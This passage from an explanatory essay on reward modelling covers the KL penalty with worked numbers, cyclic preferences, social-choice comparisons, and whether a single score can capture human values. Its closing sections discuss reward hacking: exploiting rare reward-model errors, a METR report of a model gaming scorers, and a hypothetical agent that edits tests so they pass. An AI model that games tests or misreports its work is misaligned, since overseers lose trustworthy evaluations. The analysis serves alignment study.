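where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The probabilities are then in the ratio e to 1, or about 0.73 and 0.27.

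| Policy | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Give the better response 73% of the time | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always give the better response | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Always giving the better response scores lower on this objective than not training at all. Alice would need a reward gap of about 4.6, or a weight of about 0.22, to raise the share of the better response to 99%. No finite reward can raise it to exactly 100% while the weight is positive and the reference model sometimes gives the other response. The result also depends on how often the reference model gives the better response. If it does so only 1% of the time, rewards of 1 and 0 with a weight of 1 raise this to 2.7%.

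The penalty also makes it possible to express some goals that a reward alone can't. If a reference model plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability and all three earn the same reward, the equal mixture is the only optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, every language model is optimal for some token-level reward when training includes such a penalty. So the penalty prevents some perfectly predictable policies from being optimal but allows Alice to specify random ones.

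Developers can reduce the penalty's weight or drop the penalty. *KTAE* (2025) reports that recent training for mathematical reasoning typically sets the weight to 0. Without the penalty, the limit in this example disappears, and a model that always gives the better response is optimal again.

### Judgements that go round in a circle

Even a grader that reads everything has to turn people's judgements into one number. Suppose three equally large groups of judges compare a short answer, a detailed answer and a cautious answer:

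- The first group prefers short to detailed and detailed to cautious.
- The second prefers detailed to cautious and cautious to short.
- The third prefers cautious to short and short to detailed.

Two thirds of the judges then prefer short to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to cautious, and two thirds prefer cautious to short. No set of scores, one per answer, can match all three majorities. If the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section gives all three answers the same reward, as if nobody had a preference.

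A single score can represent each group's own preferences. If the prompt shows which group the user belongs to, a reward that depends on the group can score each user's favorite answer highest. The preferences form a cycle only when developers merge the groups' judgments without recording who made them.

Direct preference optimization trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Xing points out that it keeps the same statistical link between choices and differences in reward, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Xing also mentions recent methods that drop the single score and treat preference as a game between two players. Each player chooses an answer, and the one whose answer the judges prefer wins. The methods search for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives each of the three answers a third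 of the time.

Social choice theory, which studies rules for combining many people's preferences, offers another way to compare the methods. If every pair is equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average share of the votes, which corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count. In Xing's example from the previous section, B therefore came first with an average share of 64%, against 60% for A, even though most judges preferred A to B. The game-based method picks A because it wins both of its comparisons. If the developers removed C from the data, the Bradley-Terry model would rank A first too, so including a poor third answer can change which of two better answers the model learns to give.

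But the game-based method has its own drawbacks. In the circular example, two users with the same question may get different answers by chance. A 51% majority with a slight preference also outweighs the 49% who find an answer harmful. Lambert notes that an early project at Anthropic recorded the strength of preferences on an eight-point scale, but reduced them to a choice between two answers before training the reward model. A different voting rule can't take the strength of preferences into account if the training data no longer includes it.

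Circular preferences may also arise because judges overlook something, not because they really disagree, and an equilibrium would then preserve their mistake. Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes can't distinguish these causes. No single circle stood out in those votes, and the best single score per language model lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, part of which was sampling noise. Circular preferences seem to be a minor source of error, at least in comparisons between whole models.

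### Misdescribed values or wrong scores

Some researchers think the limits matter because a single number misrepresents human values. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that reward cannot express goals with incomparable values, because it has to rank every pair of options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies a similar argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people with different and often incompatible values judge a model's outputs, and combining their choices puts these values on a common scale.

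The argument has force for decisions that affect many people at once, because a model can't give each person their preferred outcome. It is weaker for ordinary conversations. If Alice considers justice and mercy incomparable, she can give the highest score to a response that explains both options and leaves the choice to the user. A single number per response can express this, because she is ranking responses and doesn't have to rank justice against mercy. The model also has to write something, so even a training method without a reward must lead it to favour some responses over others.

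Lambert's textbook says that developers collect comparisons because it is effectively impossible to capture complex human values directly in a single reward function. But they use those comparisons to train a reward model, which also outputs a single number. The remark makes sense as a claim about how hard it is to write the function by hand or get it exactly right, but it doesn't show that no suitable function exists.

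Others see the scores themselves as the main problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, says that the quality of the reward signal fundamentally limits reinforcement learning and that reward hacking is a persistent concern. It also cites a 2025 proof by Gaikwad that no method can combine strong optimization, an accurate representation of values and robust generalization. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarizes a paper on how a reward model's training data affects the result. He takes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, as a sign that alignment remains hard.

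Errors in a reward model can matter a lot even when they are rare. Suppose the reward model correctly gives a reward of 1 to 99.9% of the reference model's responses, but wrongly gives 10 to the remaining 0.1%, which contain a flaw. With a penalty weight of 1, the formula for the best policy under the reference-model penalty raises the share of flawed responses from 0.1% to about 89%.

A weight of 3 would hold the share of flawed responses to about 2%, but it would also weaken useful training. In the earlier example with two responses, the better one would rise from 50% to only 58%, instead of 73%. Developers may still accept the penalty's limits on what they can express, because the penalty protects against a wrong reward.

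*The Specification Trap* describes the same mechanism. Developers train the reward model, freeze it and optimize the language model against it, and the language model finds responses that score highly without serving the values the score is meant to represent. The paper argues that this happens with any closed representation of values. If so, replacing the single number with a list of numbers or a preference game would not be enough to prevent this, because developers could freeze those too.

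Scorer gaming was still a problem in 2026. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, documented cases in its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites several papers from the same year on finding and reducing reward hacking, including one on monitoring a model's internal activations as the model writes.

Classing the METR case as a wrong reward rather than an inexpressible one is an inference from what a better scorer could have done. METR was testing the model, so the scores were not necessarily rewards from its training. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and gets a score of 1 if all the tests pass, but it edits the tests instead of the program. If the log contains the edit, a scorer that reads the log can give this run 0 and an honest repair 1, and this corrected score is a Markov reward at the last token. If the log doesn't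 contain the edit, no formula can help without better records. Splitting the original score into a list of numbers would not catch the edit either, because every entry based on the test results would still count the run as a success.
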